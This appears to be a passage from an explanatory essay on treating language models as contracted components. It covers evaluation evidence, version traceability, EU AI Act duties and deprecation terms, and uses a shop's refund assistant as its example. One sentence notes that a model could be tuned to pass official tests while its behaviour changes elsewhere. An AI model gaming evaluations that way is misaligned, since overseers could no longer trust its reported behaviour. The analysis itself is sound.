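Some evidence also loses its value when the surroundings change. If engineers compile the fuel program for a new processor, they have to rerun its tests, because the compiler or its settings may introduce a fault. They can reuse a review showing that the test plan covers all the requirements, because the plan has not changed. Graydon and Bate suggest keeping the two kinds of evidence apart. A finished argument would cover whatever holds everywhere, and the next company would fill in a template with its own results for the rest.

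They also add two fields to the usual assumptions and guarantees. One records how much confidence the evidence justifies, and the other whether the clause might still change. For example, one clause limits reading the fuel sensor to a millisecond, assuming a particular compiler and processor, and is labelled "informative only". Someone choosing a part can use that figure to judge whether the part is likely to be fast enough, but can't rely on it in a safety argument.

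A general-purpose language model is an extreme case of a part built out of context. The supplier doesn't know the shop's prompt or its customers, so a published score can help the shop choose a model but can't replace a test on the shop's own messages. Suppliers can't remove the need for that test by collecting more examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes data as the specification of a learned component, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

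Hosting companies can also change a model's numerical precision, which is comparable to recompiling it. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its replies. Abraham and Bucknall found one host that disclosed the precision at which it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and another that did not. If the shop changes hosts, it should therefore repeat its tests even if the model's name stays the same.

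### Which model did the supplier test?

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation.

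OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but does not connect either name to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a version customers could request. A closer link is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version with that code.

Abraham and Bucknall also count six of the nine suppliers as restricting independent tests. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five prohibit using the service to build competing products, which a supplier could perhaps interpret as covering published comparisons. A shop that privately tests how well a model reads refund requests faces less risk from such a clause, but it should check the terms before publishing the results.

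### Contracts in the legal sense

The shop's legal rights against a supplier come from the sales terms and from legislation, not from a software contract. In the European Union, the AI Act adds two relevant duties.

Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The documentation must cover matters including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, and what integrating it requires. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The European Commission can fine these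 suppliers from 2 August 2026.

Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company that supplies a component for such a system must have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, takes over the provider's duties for that system.

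The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 25. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring and August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. Builders should check which date applies before relying on the article. The refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would have to negotiate such an agreement without help from Article 25.

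Neither article requires a minimum accuracy, or a notice period before a supplier retires a model. Abraham and Bucknall add that rules on AI often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them in terms of behaviour. The Commission's guidance on modified models uses an amount of computation as its threshold, which suits retraining but misses a new filter or hidden instruction. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose that a large shift in capability should require a new evaluation, measurable drift should require updated documentation, and any change to parts such as filters or hidden instructions should appear in a public log. Their thresholds are only illustrations so far, and a supplier could tune a model to stay within them on the official tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere.

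Suppliers make firmer promises about how long a version will last. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. It also publishes dates before which it will not retire its current models, and has committed to preserving the weights of retired ones, though this doesn't help a shop that can't send requests to them. Google publishes the earliest date on which it may shut down each generally available model. The shop can copy these terms into its contract as context conditions and plan its tests around them. The terms cover only a model's availability, and none of them ensures that its replacement will pass the shop's tests.

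Some suppliers also describe how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Such a description is a claim about what the supplier is trying to achieve, whereas an engineering guarantee is a claim about the component itself, which one violation under the stated assumptions proves false. If the model invents a refund policy, its training has fallen short, but the description of what the supplier intended may still be accurate. Suppliers also seldom state in these descriptions how often the model will behave as intended, or on what kinds of input. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine suppliers tied its content policy to a particular model version.

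Published test results are closer to a guarantee and could serve as credentials in Shaw's sense. They would be more useful if customers could tell which version they describe.

The shop can still use a description of intended behaviour as a source of rules. If the supplier wants its model to admit when it lacks information, the shop can make that a rule, add a scenario in which the refund record is missing, and count how often the model complies. The shop should record the result in its contract, with the model version and the date. A court might also treat a specific published claim as a binding promise, depending on the sales terms and local law. But winning in court would only compensate the shop after the wrong refunds had gone out, so the shop should keep the limit on refunds in its own code.
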